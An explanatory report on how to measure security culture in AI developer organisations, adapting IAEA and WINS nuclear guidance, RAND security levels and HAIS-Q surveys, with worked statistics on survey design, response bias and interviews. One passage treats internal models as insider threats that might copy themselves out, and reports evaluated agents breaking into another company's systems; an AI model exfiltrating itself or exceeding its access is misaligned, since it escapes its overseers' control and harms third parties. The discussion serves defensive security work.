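# Measuring security culture in AI developer organisations

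## What security culture means in an AI company

Security culture is the set of shared beliefs, norms and habits that shape how people in an organisation protect its information, systems and other assets. It shows mostly in small decisions that nobody supervises. For example, a researcher might copy a file to a personal laptop because the approved route is slow, and a colleague who notices might mention it or decide that it is somebody else's business. These decisions have become important in companies that build advanced AI, because some of what the companies hold would be very valuable to a rival or a foreign government, and one person could memorise some of it.

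One of the most detailed accounts of security culture comes from the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear technology, published its first guide to security culture in 2008 and a method for assessing it in 2017. The 2017 guide, *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, defines security culture as an "assembly of characteristics, attitudes and behaviours" that supports, enhances and sustains nuclear security. Under this definition only helpful habits count, so a site with bad habits has little security culture. The plainer definition above is neutral, so every company has a security culture, whether good or bad.

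The IAEA wants assessors to compare a site's security culture with an optimal one, which requires knowing what an optimal culture looks like. The nuclear industry can draw on decades of practice to judge this, but AI companies are too young to have a comparable record. It is probably safer to describe their culture first and grade it later.

### Controls, training, climate and safety

A technical control is a device or software that restricts what people can do, such as encryption, or a gateway that lets a researcher run a model without copying it. The IAEA warns that an organisation with good technical systems stays vulnerable if it underestimates the human factor. The human factor matters because people configure the controls and grant security exceptions, which are recorded permissions to proceed without meeting a requirement.

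The boundary between control and culture also moves. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) recommends that companies facing serious attackers enforce policies "through code rather than manual compliance". Each time a company does this, one fewer decision depends on staff habits. An assessor therefore cannot tell from habits alone whether a company with careful staff and few controls is easier to steal from than one with careless staff and many controls.

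Awareness training gives people knowledge, which is different from security culture. RAND lists periodic security training for all employees and management's promotion of a "security mindset" as separate measures. That distinction seems right, since a person can pass a phishing quiz and still lend a colleague a password.

Security climate is what staff think, at a given moment, their company expects and rewards on security. Surveys mostly measure this climate, which can shift within weeks after a breach in the news or a stern meeting, while the underlying culture hardly changes.

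Safety culture, the older concept, concerns accidents. It grew out of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and the IAEA later built its model of security culture on the same foundations. Security concerns deliberate or unauthorised acts, and thieves, unlike accidents, adapt to the precautions against them. The IAEA wants the two cultures to reinforce each other, and often they will. They can also conflict, because safety staff usually want the report of a mistake shared widely so that others learn from it, while security staff may want to restrict the same report to a few people.

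The IAEA observes that most nuclear workers now take responsibility for safety but are still divided over security. The word "safety" is a further source of confusion in AI companies, where it usually refers to how models behave. A company can employ many people who worry about dangerous models and still be lax about who can copy those models.

### Schein's three layers

The IAEA took its theory of culture from Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist. In the definition it quotes from him, a culture is a pattern of basic assumptions that a group learned while solving its problems. The group considers these assumptions valid because they worked well enough, so it teaches them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. Schein divided culture into three layers.

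Artefacts are what an observer can see: equipment, documents, work processes, behaviour. In an AI company the log of who has had access to the model weights is an artefact. (Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves, and whoever copies them has the model.)

Stated values, which Schein called espoused values, are the principles leaders say they believe in. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, is an example. As quoted in the 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the framework requires additional safety and security controls during development for models at or approaching the "Critical" capability level, whether or not OpenAI deploys them externally.

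Underlying assumptions are beliefs that people take for granted and seldom discuss. For example, staff at an AI company might assume that anyone good enough to be hired can be trusted with everything. This assumption would not appear in any policy document, but it might explain why nobody objects when access lists grow.

Schein held that underlying assumptions drive behaviour, but assessors can only infer them, unreliably, from the layers above. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a misconfigured content system at Anthropic exposed information about its Mythos Preview model in March 2026, before the company meant to release it, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. An outsider might conclude that staff assumed security didn't cover publishing tools, but the two lapses could also have been isolated mistakes by a couple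 of people.

The layers also help to separate the stated priority, which is what leaders say comes first, from the enacted priority, which is what their decisions show comes first when goals conflict. The enacted priority can be observed only when such a conflict arises.

### The IAEA model

The IAEA kept Schein's assumptions and values, and split his artefacts into three parts. The result has five elements.

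| Element | Schein's layer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and attitudes | Underlying assumptions | A credible threat exists; nuclear security is important |
| Guiding principles | Stated values | Motivation; leadership; commitment and responsibility; professionalism and competence; learning and improvement |
| Management systems (17 characteristics) | Artefacts | Visible security policy; clear roles; performance measurement; work environment; training and qualification; work management; information security; operation and maintenance; continual checks of trustworthiness; quality assurance; change management; feedback; contingency plans and drills; self-assessment; dealings with the regulator; coordination with off-site organisations; record keeping |
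| Leadership behaviour (8 characteristics) | Artefacts | Setting expectations; using authority; making decisions; overseeing the work; involving staff; communicating well; raising performance; motivating people |
| Personnel behaviour (5 characteristics) | Artefacts | Professional conduct; answering for one's own actions; following procedures; working as a team; vigilance |

Everything else depends on the two beliefs in the top row. If staff do not think that anyone would attack, they will treat the procedures as mere paperwork. For each of the 30 characteristics, the IAEA supplies indicators, which are observable signs of something nobody can observe directly. The indicators for "visible security policy", for instance, include whether the security function has a respected status in the organisation and whether staff and contractors can give examples of what the policy means. The IAEA's assessment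 procedure uses these indicators, though the agency concedes that they cannot reveal underlying attitudes.

The IAEA itself says that only two of the 17 management systems in its model, the visible policy and information security, are specific to security, and that most of the others overlap with the general running of an organisation. A high score could therefore reflect good general management rather than a strong security culture. The IAEA also asserts, without giving figures, that most security lapses come from human failings and that a defective organisational culture is behind most of those failings. This may well be true, but much of the argument for measuring culture depends on it.

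The IAEA lists five attitudes that it expects assessors to encounter among staff, which is more immediately useful. Suppose an AI company announces that researchers must now work with model weights only through a restricted interface.

- *Ownership*: a researcher treats the rule's purpose as their own affair, and reports that an old computing cluster still allows direct copying.
- *Participation*: a researcher looks for a flexible way of meeting the purpose, perhaps by suggesting a change that makes the interface both safer and faster.
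- *Compliance*: a researcher uses the interface because the rule says so, and keeps quiet about the old cluster.
- *Apathy*: a researcher uses whichever route happens to be open.
- *Avoidance*: a researcher thinks the rule unnecessary or harmful, and looks for a way round it.

Counting rule violations won't distinguish the compliant researcher from the one with a sense of ownership, though only the second would have mentioned the cluster. The IAEA offers the five as a sample and doesn't claim that they form a scale or that each person has only one.

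The IAEA points out that an organisation's culture is seldom uniform, and that the important divide is between security personnel and everyone else. People with explicit security duties understand why those duties matter, while others may think that security is somebody else's job and that nothing they do affects it. The IAEA wants assessors to treat security culture as the sum of these two subcultures and to study the difference between them.

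An AI company probably has more than two security cultures. Researchers, infrastructure engineers and product teams do different work and admire different people, and contractors may share none of their habits. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given to a third-party contractor. A company-wide average would hide how contractors differ from the rest of the company.

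### What an AI company protects, and from whom

Model weights come first on most lists of assets to protect, and RAND gives the economic reason. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but a thief who has a model's weights can run it for a fraction of a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), without restrictions or monitoring. Weights are also relatively easy to guard because they are large, reaching terabytes in the biggest models, and most people who use them do not need to read them in full.

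Algorithmic insights are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a way of curating training data or running a trained model at lower cost. Better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Insights are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of the most valuable are short enough to be overheard in casual conversation.

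For this second RAND report, the researchers consulted 20 experts, who repeatedly named human routes as the most serious concern, including casual conversations, conference talks and colleagues who say slightly too much. This is expert opinion and isn't based on a count of thefts, but it suggests that protecting insights depends on culture far more than protecting weights does, because no technical control can filter what a researcher says over dinner.

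Internal systems, another group of assets, include source code, training infrastructure and models that a company runs only for its own staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists some of these models: versions without safeguards, which researchers use in testing, and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. The last group is user data, meaning the conversations and files that customers provide. RAND's work on weights and insights does not cover user data, and staff who guard weights carefully may be lax about who reads customers' chats.

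RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and defines a security level (SL) for each. For each level, the table lists the attackers a system should be able to thwart, the maximum size of their operations as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce it, and some of the measures concerning people that RAND adds.

| Level | Attackers | Size of operation | Measures concerning people |
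|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Regular training for all; management promotes a security mindset |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Insider threat programme; scheme for reporting risks |
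| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Occasional integrity tests of staff; leak prevention ranks above other goals |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Supervised access for everyone; security ranks far above availability |

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages. RAND places insiders at security level 3 (SL3) because they start with access, although they have far less money and skill than a crime syndicate. It calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, which is not designed to stop them.

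Further down the right-hand column, the requirements shift from things a company can buy, such as training, to priorities it must act on and that take time to establish, such as putting leak prevention above other organisational goals. RAND's experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2. At the top two levels, they disagreed most about measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

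*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale of security levels, but also says that Anthropic's lapses in spring 2026 show a low baseline of security. These are one commentator's judgements and no substitute for an audit. Both can be true because RAND's levels are lists of measures, and a company can adopt most of the SL3 measures while somebody leaves a content system open.

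An AI company's own models are another possible adversary, one with no counterpart at a power station. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats an internally deployed model as a potential insider threat that might, for example, try to copy itself out of the company's systems. Agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer, can also pose a threat while they are being tested. In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of a milder problem, that a coding assistant with wide access may show confidential material to staff who have no right to see it. The IAEA's belief that "a credible threat exists" therefore has to cover spies, colleagues and software, and staff who take one of these threats seriously may find another slightly ridiculous.

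### Where the nuclear model fits, and where it doesn't

Much of the nuclear industry's thinking on security culture applies to AI companies. Both nuclear organisations and AI companies hold something that could do great harm in the wrong hands, and both must worry about trusted people. The IAEA's account of complacency applies almost word for word. The causes it lists include the absence of any crisis, scarce resources, and structures that focus employees on narrow functional goals. Benchmark results are such a goal for a research team whose standing depends on them.

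Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the assumption that AI is too novel for older lessons about safety to apply. They identify organisational failings in AI development that are familiar from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Their cases are mainly accidents and other failures without an adversary, so they are more relevant to how organisations ignore warnings than to how organisations stop thieves.

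Nuclear security practices fit AI companies poorly, first, because someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place. Stolen nuclear material is gone, and the IAEA's requirement to update records whenever material moves gives a site a chance of noticing. An AI company can watch for large transfers because weight files are large, but no inventory will show that someone has taken an idea out of the company.

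Many AI researchers come from academia, where people earn a reputation by sharing results, and they work in homes, shared offices and conference venues as well as on guarded premises. The nuclear model assumes a workforce that expects restrictions, but research laboratories introduce them later and have to justify them to people who remember working without them.

Speed makes a security culture harder to maintain. Kroll and colleagues describe "permanent rush cultures", in which people who fall behind schedule make up the time by cutting into safety margins. They find this pattern in AI companies that prize speed and novelty for fear of losing ground to competitors. Fast hiring adds to the difficulty because, in Schein's definition, a group passes on its assumptions by teaching them to newcomers. A company that doubled its staff in a year would have only one experienced colleague for every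 new one, and perhaps fewer in the teams that grew most. On Schein's account, the experienced staff would teach whatever had worked before. If the company succeeded through speed and free exchange of ideas, they will teach newcomers to work that way, regardless of its security policy.

AI companies also lack a regulator with a long history. Dealing with the regulator is one of the IAEA's 17 management characteristics. Security culture also has legal standing in the nuclear field, as one of the 12 fundamental principles of an amended convention on protecting nuclear material, in force since 2016 for the states that joined it. RAND, by contrast, wrote its security levels to align with voluntary company policies. An assessor who used the IAEA's list at an AI company would have to leave some entries nearly blank, and should not fill them with whatever the company publishes.

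### Silbey's objection

The sociologist Susan Silbey warns that engineers tend to treat culture as an instrument, like an operating system that an organisation can install. Kroll and colleagues take up her warning and describe culture instead as a set of norms, meanings and practices shaped by history and power. Culture affects which actions people consider available and legitimate, but it does not carry out those actions. Although a good culture may permit a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, whether the junior pilot prevails depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

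Much writing on security can make culture seem like an item on a checklist. RAND, for example, lists promoting a security mindset in the same table as disk encryption. The IAEA calls security culture a major tool against insiders and describes leaders imprinting assumptions on their subordinates. Yet it also tells managers never to begin with the idea of changing the culture, and to start from the specific problems the organisation faces.

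The objection undercuts the claim that raising a culture score will lower the risk of theft by a matching amount, though measurement can still be useful. It also means that assessors have to look at authority, which matters as much as attitude. Before the Challenger launch, a few engineers warned repeatedly about the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Those engineers would have scored well on vigilance. The corresponding question in an AI company is whether a security engineer has the power to delay a launch, and whether the company settled this before it set the launch date.

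## Staff surveys

A survey is the cheapest way to find out what a large number of employees think about security, and the IAEA usually puts it first in an assessment. Everyone answers the same questions, and people can criticise the company without giving their names. The first survey is also a baseline for later ones if some of the questions stay the same. The IAEA warns assessors not to draw early conclusions, even from a very good result, because a survey may miss the deeper layers of culture.

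### From indicator to statement

Assessors who follow the IAEA's method first choose a characteristic that looks weak, such as adherence to procedures. They then pick 25 to 35 related indicators and turn each into a statement that respondents rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

Each survey statement should cover only one topic. One indicator is that staff understand their security responsibilities and that the organisation encourages them to ask when they are unsure. An employee who understands them but has never felt encouraged to ask can't rate both parts with one number, so the IAEA keeps only the part about encouragement. Personal wording also helps, because employees know whether they find the instructions clear, but few know whether everyone in the organisation does. Some statements should still concern colleagues and managers, since these show how respondents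 see other people's behaviour. The IAEA is wary of words like "adequately" and "reasonably", which readers interpret differently, though it concedes that they sometimes prompt useful comments.

These rules are hard to follow, and the IAEA's own sample survey does not always follow them. One statement says that security instructions are easy to follow because they are clear and user friendly, which covers at least two topics. Another says that the organisation engages psychologists and human factors specialists, which most staff would have no way of knowing. The sample also has 50 statements. The IAEA allows 40 to 60 minutes for 25 to 35 statements, so 50 would take about 80 minutes at the same pace. The IAEA lists fatigue among the pitfalls of surveys.

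The table applies the rules to researchers in an AI company.

| Indicator | Survey statement |
|---|---|
| Staff promptly report faults in how procedures work in practice | If I found a way to copy model weights outside the approved interface, I would report it that day. |
| Staff avoid shortcuts | In the past month, I have kept unreleased research code only on approved systems. |
| Staff seek guidance when unsure | I know whom to ask before I discuss an unpublished method outside the company. |
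| Staff feel safe from reprisal when they report errors | I could report a security mistake of my own without harming my career here. |
| New: access follows need | I can open only the code repositories that my work requires. |

The last statement is not directly based on any of the indicators above. It responds to a complaint by former and current insiders that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. A company can compare the replies with its access records.

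The first statement is weaker because it is hypothetical and therefore easy to agree with. Asking whether people had ever reported such a fault would be more revealing, but few researchers will have found one. The second covers a definite, recent period, but anyone who honestly disagrees with it is admitting to breaking the rules. None of the five statements covers a conflict between security and a deadline, which would show how much priority security gets in practice.

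Every statement needs a "not applicable" box. A researcher who never handles unreleased code should tick it for the second statement, and the assessors then leave that reply out of the average. Respondents who choose the neutral answer should explain why in a comment, because they may see both good and bad points or may never have thought about the matter.

The IAEA also advises trying the survey on a pilot group of 12 to 15 people from different parts of the organisation. In an AI company, the pilot might well show that people disagree about what "approved systems" means. If half the researchers think it includes a personal laptop with company software on it, answers to the second statement will depend on how people interpret the term as much as on what they do.

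### The WINS survey

The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), an organisation in Vienna that publishes guidance for the nuclear industry, offers a much shorter survey in *Nuclear Security Culture*, a guide revised in 2016. Employees rate 20 statements on a scale from 1 to 9, which takes about 20 minutes. WINS adapted the statements from an American industry body's list of the traits of a healthy safety culture. The guide reports no tests of whether the survey is reliable or valid, so the case for using it depends on its writers' judgement.

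Some of the statements would suit an AI company almost unchanged, such as "It would be easy to steal things from this site undetected" and one saying that managers sometimes expect shortcuts that break the security rules. An AI company would have to drop others, about guards and searches at the entrance, or move them to the section of the survey that contractors fill in at data centres.

The IAEA recommends wording all survey statements positively, so that disagreement always points to a weakness. WINS words seven of its 20 statements so that strong disagreement is the good answer, to catch people who tick "strongly agree" without reading. Someone who did that throughout an all-positive survey would give the company a perfect score. On the WINS survey, the same person would average 6.2 out of 9 once the assessors had reversed the scores of the seven negative statements, and their contradictory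 answers would be easy to spot.

Disagreeing with a reversed statement such as "I do not feel confident" creates a double negative, which confuses tired readers and the many people at AI companies who work in a second language. WINS probably still has the better policy, as long as assessors write the reversed statements without "not".

The two organisations also differ in how much they ask about respondents. The IAEA's form has one background question, on whether the respondent belongs to the security staff. WINS asks for gender, age range and employment group, with eight example groups, so that managers can compare departments. Two genders, five age ranges and eight groups make 80 possible combinations. In a laboratory of 200 people, that averages two or three people per combination, and many respondents would be easy to identify. A small company would do better to ask for one broad group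 and publish no result for fewer than about ten people.

WINS insists that the security department should not run the survey, because others could accuse the department of self-interest. It also notes that organisations struggle to convince employees that a computer-based survey is anonymous. This is likely a bigger problem in an AI company, where most staff know how much a server can log.

### What an average hides

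The IAEA averages the replies to each statement and gives the result a colour. On the seven-point scale, an average below 4 is red (a weakness), between 4 and 5 is yellow (grounds for concern), and above 5 is green. The colours are meant to avoid false precision, but a small difference near a boundary can still change the rating. In one of the IAEA's two sample results, 100 people average 5.08, which is green. If those people were a random sample of a large workforce, the margin of error would be about 0.2 either way, so the true average could easily be yellow. The instructions also tell people with no opinion to mark 4, so a team with no opinions about security would average exactly 4 and avoid a red rating.

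The other sample result has an average of 4.78, and the IAEA presents it as a workforce with conflicting views. Of the 100 people, 72 agree to some degree and 19 disagree, compared with 82 and 8 in the first sample. The averages differ by only 0.3, so an assessor also has to look at how widely the replies are spread.

A common measure of agreement within a group is the index r_wg:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ², where σ² = (A² − 1)/12

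Here s² is the variance of the actual replies, the average squared distance from their mean. A is the number of points on the scale, and σ² is the variance expected if people answered at random, with every point equally likely. The index is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when the replies vary as much as random ones. It can fall below 0, for example when half the staff choose each end of the scale.

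In a hypothetical AI laboratory of 200 people, 100 reply to a statement on a five-point scale. The 20 security staff who reply all choose 5. Of the 80 researchers who reply, 40 choose 2 and 40 choose 3. If replies were spread evenly across the five points, their variance (σ²) would be 24/12, or 2.

| Group | Replies | Mean | Variance | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | 20 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
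| Researchers | 80 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Everyone | 100 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.40 |

The security staff are completely confident and the researchers lean towards disagreement, with each group close to unanimous. Together they produce an overall mean of 3.0, which could be mistaken for lukewarm views across the company. The low overall index of 0.40 is a sign that the mean combines two subcultures.

The assessors can identify the two groups only because the form recorded each person's group. If the real division were instead between, say, people who came from universities and people who came from industry, the assessors would see the low index but would have to look for the reason in interviews.

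A high r_wg can also mislead. Researchers often treat 0.70 as adequate agreement, but the standard formula compares the variance of the replies with that of random answers across the whole scale, and bored employees tend to tick somewhere between neutral and "strongly agree". On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2 across all five points but only 0.67 across the top three. A group whose replies have a variance of 0.6 would therefore get an r_wg of 0.70 from the standard formula, but only 0.10 if the comparison were with random answers among the top three points.

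The IAEA's two sample results score about 0.72 and 0.59 by the standard formula, so the index ranks them correctly. It doesn't show that the second has two peaks, which is obvious from a bar chart of the replies. Assessors should probably draw the chart before calculating the index.

### People who don't answer

Suppose a laboratory surveys its 200 staff and 100 reply, 70 of whom say they would report a security concern. The share for all staff would be 35% if none of the other 100 would say the same, and 85% if all of them would. Without further assumptions, the survey shows only that the share lies between those figures. The width of this range, 50 percentage points, equals the share of staff who did not reply.

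WINS gives a table of how many replies a company needs. For a workforce of 500, it lists 220 replies for a margin of error of 5 percentage points and 80 for a margin of 10. These figures are sound if the people who reply are a random sample. On that assumption, the laboratory's 70% would be accurate to within about six points. That margin is justified if the assessors picked 100 people at random and all of them replied. If they invited all 200 and half did not reply, the safe range is 35% to 85%.

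People who don't reply are unlikely to be typical. Researchers close to a model launch have little time to fill in a survey, and staff who distrust management may suspect that someone will trace their answers. Both groups matter a great deal to an assessment of security culture, and the second is probably less willing than average to report a concern. The IAEA holds that staff will answer frankly only if participation is voluntary, so a company can't solve the problem by making the survey compulsory.

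Uneven response rates also distort the average. If the laboratory in the earlier example has 20 security staff and 180 researchers, all of the security staff replied but fewer than half of the researchers did. Weighting each group by its true size lowers the mean from 3.0 to 2.75. This correction assumes that the researchers who did not reply would have answered like those who did, which may make the laboratory look better than it is. Assessors can at least record how many people in each group replied, without collecting names, and avoid running the survey in the weeks before a launch.

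### The HAIS-Q and reliability

Kathryn Parsons and other Australian researchers developed the Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q) for ordinary workplaces, and tests of it have been published. Respondents rate 63 statements on a five-point scale, covering seven areas: passwords, email, internet use, social media, mobile devices, information handling and incident reporting. The statements are about what respondents know of the rules, what they think of them and what they do. The questionnaire is based on the theory that better knowledge improves attitudes, which improve behaviour.

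*A Reliable Measure of Information Security Awareness and the Identification of Bias* (McCormac, Calic and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of the questionnaire's reliability. In the study, 531 working Australians completed the questionnaire online, and 207 of them completed it again three to four weeks later. Excluding ten outliers left 197 people.

One test was whether the statements belong together, for which the usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

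α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σsᵢ²/s_T²)

In this formula, k is the number of statements, sᵢ² is the variance of the replies to one statement, and s_T² is the variance of people's total scores. If the replies to different statements are uncorrelated, the variance of the totals is the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. If the same people score high on every statement, the totals vary much more and alpha approaches 1. By convention, an alpha of 0.70 is acceptable. The whole HAIS-Q reached 0.96, and its seven areas each scored between 0.75 and 0.84.

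An alpha of 0.96 sounds as if the 63 statements measure almost the same thing, but much of the figure comes from the length of the questionnaire. When the statements have similar variances, alpha depends only on their number and on the average correlation r between them:

α = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

With 63 statements, an average correlation of only 0.28 between them is enough for an alpha of 0.96. A long survey can therefore have a high alpha even if it measures several loosely related things, or little more than how agreeable people are. McCormac and colleagues themselves caution that a high alpha doesn't always reflect high internal consistency.

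The other test was whether people got similar scores the second time. The correlation between the two total scores was 0.88, which is high. But this only shows that people kept their places relative to one another. The correlation would have been just as high if a breach in the news had raised everybody's score by 20 points. The result suggests that the survey is reliable, but it doesn't show how stable the climate in a company is.

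Average scores rose from 251.5 to 255.6 out of a possible 315 between the two tests. Only two people had received security training in the meantime, but about 40 said the first questionnaire had made them more aware of the risks. McCormac and colleagues consider the rise too small to matter and recommend the HAIS-Q for judging whether training works. A company using it for this purpose would need a comparison group without the training, since it might otherwise credit the training with an effect of the questionnaire.

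For an AI company, the larger concern is that the HAIS-Q may not measure security culture. It is designed to measure information security awareness, which McCormac and colleagues define through a person's knowledge, attitude and self-reported behaviour. Culture belongs to a group, and the 197 Australians worked for unknown employers in more than a dozen sectors, so the study couldn't show whether scores distinguish one organisation from another. The questionnaire also covers general topics such as passwords, and a researcher could manage passwords well and still describe an unpublished training method to a friend at a rival company.

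The average Australian respondent scored about 4 out of 5 per statement. Software engineers would presumably score higher, which would leave little room to tell a careful team from a careless one. But *Validation and application of the human aspects of information security* (2024), which used the HAIS-Q with university students, found that awareness and behaviour became markedly worse as students advanced in their studies. The participants weren't employees, but an AI company with many former doctoral students shouldn't assume that they are careful.

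### Do scores predict behaviour?

The best evidence that HAIS-Q scores relate to behaviour comes from Pattinson, Zwaans and colleagues (2017), in *The Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q)*. They had 112 university students complete the questionnaire and then take part in a laboratory experiment on phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to obtain passwords or other information. Students with higher scores did better. In a second study, of 505 working Australians, they used factor analysis, a method for finding which answers vary together, and concluded that the questionnaire was sound.

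This is a real test of validity because it compares what people wrote about themselves with something they did. But the conditions favour the HAIS-Q, because recognising a fraudulent email is largely a matter of knowledge, which the questionnaire measures directly, and students in a laboratory have no deadline and nothing to gain from a shortcut. The result is weaker evidence that the HAIS-Q can predict whether someone will report a friend's unauthorised copy of a model.

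Predicting breaches is much harder, because there are few companies and few known breaches. If 12 AI companies ran the same survey and thieves then stole from two of them, both victims would come from the lower-scoring half about 23% of the time even if the scores had no predictive value. Undiscovered thefts would make the comparison even less reliable, since a company with poor security may also be poor at noticing losses. Surveys held after a breach are also hard to interpret, because the breach may have made staff more careful.

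WINS classes attitude surveys as leading indicators, which concern future performance, and incident counts as lagging ones. It rightly says that incident counts reveal little when incidents are rare. But that rarity also makes it hard to show that surveys predict incidents, so for now their predictive value is mostly assumed. A company could test more modest predictions, such as whether teams with low scores on the statement about approved systems also keep more code in the wrong places. It would have to compare whole teams, because linking answers to individuals would end the survey's anonymity.

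### Flattering answers

People tend to answer survey questions in ways that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. McCormac and colleagues tried to detect it with three "over-claiming" statements, one of which was that safe passwords must include the letter "v". No such rule exists, so anyone who agrees is claiming knowledge they can't have.

The three statements had an alpha of 0.53 in the first test and 0.55 in the second, well short of 0.70. By the formula above, the average correlation between them was about 0.27, almost the same as for the full 63-statement questionnaire, so alpha was low because there were too few statements. McCormac and colleagues suspected this and proposed using seven. At the same correlation, seven statements would have an alpha of about 0.72.

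A longer set of questions would still not distinguish staff who lie from staff who are confused about passwords. An AI company could write a better trap question by asking staff whether they had read an invented policy. However, WINS advises against trick questions, and researchers who discovered the trap might stop trusting company surveys.

The bias also complicates comparisons between companies. McCormac and colleagues suggest that staff in a punitive workplace may be more inclined to give the desirable answer because they fear the consequences of admitting to bad habits. If so, a company that punishes every mistake could wrongly rank above one whose staff feel free to be honest.

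Anonymity reduces the bias. So does asking people about their colleagues instead of themselves, though they know less about their colleagues' habits. A method called randomised response goes further by hiding what any single "yes" means. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 100 people are asked whether they broke a security rule in the past month and 62 answer "yes", the coin accounts for about 50 of those answers. The other 12 come from the roughly 50 people who answered truthfully, which suggests that 24% broke a rule. This estimate is imprecise, because with 100 replies the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. The method could work in a company with thousands of staff but would be almost no help in a laboratory of 200.

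### Surveys of AI company staff

No AI company appears to have published a survey of its staff on security, though some may well run them privately. Such surveys were also uncommon in the nuclear industry when WINS wrote its guide. WINS suggested that leaders feared compromising confidential arrangements by discussing them with employees. WINS also tells companies to assume that the results will become public, so a company seeking investors may prefer not to run a survey.

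The nearest thing to a staff survey of security culture is a survey about speaking up. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports Movchan Agency's finding that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% said they feared losing shares in the company.

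The question behind the headline figure would break the IAEA's rule of one topic per statement. Someone who kept quiet about a chatbot's wrong dates counts the same as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous model, and the remaining 18% could include people who never had a concern to raise. "AI workers" is also a broad description, so the figure is not reliable evidence about the few companies that build the most advanced models. The reasons for keeping quiet are more interesting because they could also affect survey answers. A researcher who fears losing shares over a remark in a meeting may have the same fear about a company questionnaire, and so may hold back when answering it.

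*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only xAI's framework mentions surveying employees, and those surveys are about their expectations of AI progress, such as gains in capabilities and benchmark results. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also mentions anonymous staff surveys, in connection with risk culture.

The closest evidence on security itself comes from interviews. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* describes a 2024 report for the US State Department, which stated that many technical staff at leading laboratories privately thought their security was too weak to withstand a sustained theft attempt by a sophisticated attacker. Nobody outside the companies knows how many staff hold this view. An anonymous survey that included the WINS statement about undetected theft could estimate the number.

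## Interviews and public testimony by staff

When employees say their company is easy to steal from, an interviewer can follow up by asking what they have seen that makes them think so, whereas a survey could only count how many hold that view. The IAEA uses interviews to study the less tangible parts of a culture, such as the assumptions people make when they reason about security and what their leaders notice or ignore.

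One of the IAEA's worked cases shows how interviews help. In an imaginary organisation, many employees agree that security is a clearly recognised value, and many others disagree. The assessors begin with four possible explanations: security staff and everyone else may have conflicting subcultures, new recruits may be slow to adopt the organisation's ways, senior managers may be setting a bad example, or the managers' messages may not be getting through. After further interviews, they drop the first two. The IAEA suggests that managers might set a bad example through a tradition of letting senior people and important visitors skip the tedious checks. Questionnaire writers wouldn't have asked about that tradition unless they already knew of it.

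### Types of interview

The IAEA describes three kinds of individual interview, as well as focus groups. The last column of the table includes some drawbacks that would matter particularly in an AI company.

| Type | How it works | Main use | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | The interviewer reads out closed questions | Getting an answer to every question | Adds little to a survey, and removes the anonymity |
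| Semi-structured | The interviewer has prepared topics but follows up freely | Reasons, examples, unwritten rules | Slow; needs trained interviewers |
| Unstructured | No set questions | Topics nobody expected | Answers are hard to compare |
| Focus group | Several people discuss a few prepared questions | Broad issues; people form views by hearing others | Few will admit a lapse in front of colleagues |

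The IAEA sees little advantage in structured interviews except that they compel people to take part, which seems to conflict with its own rule that participation must be voluntary. Most of its advice is about semi-structured interviews. Focus groups produce a lot of material quickly, but in an AI company the participants may work on projects they aren't supposed to discuss with one another.

The IAEA suggests interviewing 5 to 10% of the target population, which in a laboratory of 200 people means 10 to 20. Suppose 20 of the 200 know that colleagues copy model weights outside the approved interface. If the assessors pick 15 people at random, the chance that at least one of them knows is about 81%. If only half of those who know would tell the assessors, the chance of hearing about it falls to about 55%. Interviews are even worse at showing how common a practice is. If 3 of the 15 describe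 the copying, the true share of staff who know of it could be from about 5% to nearly half.

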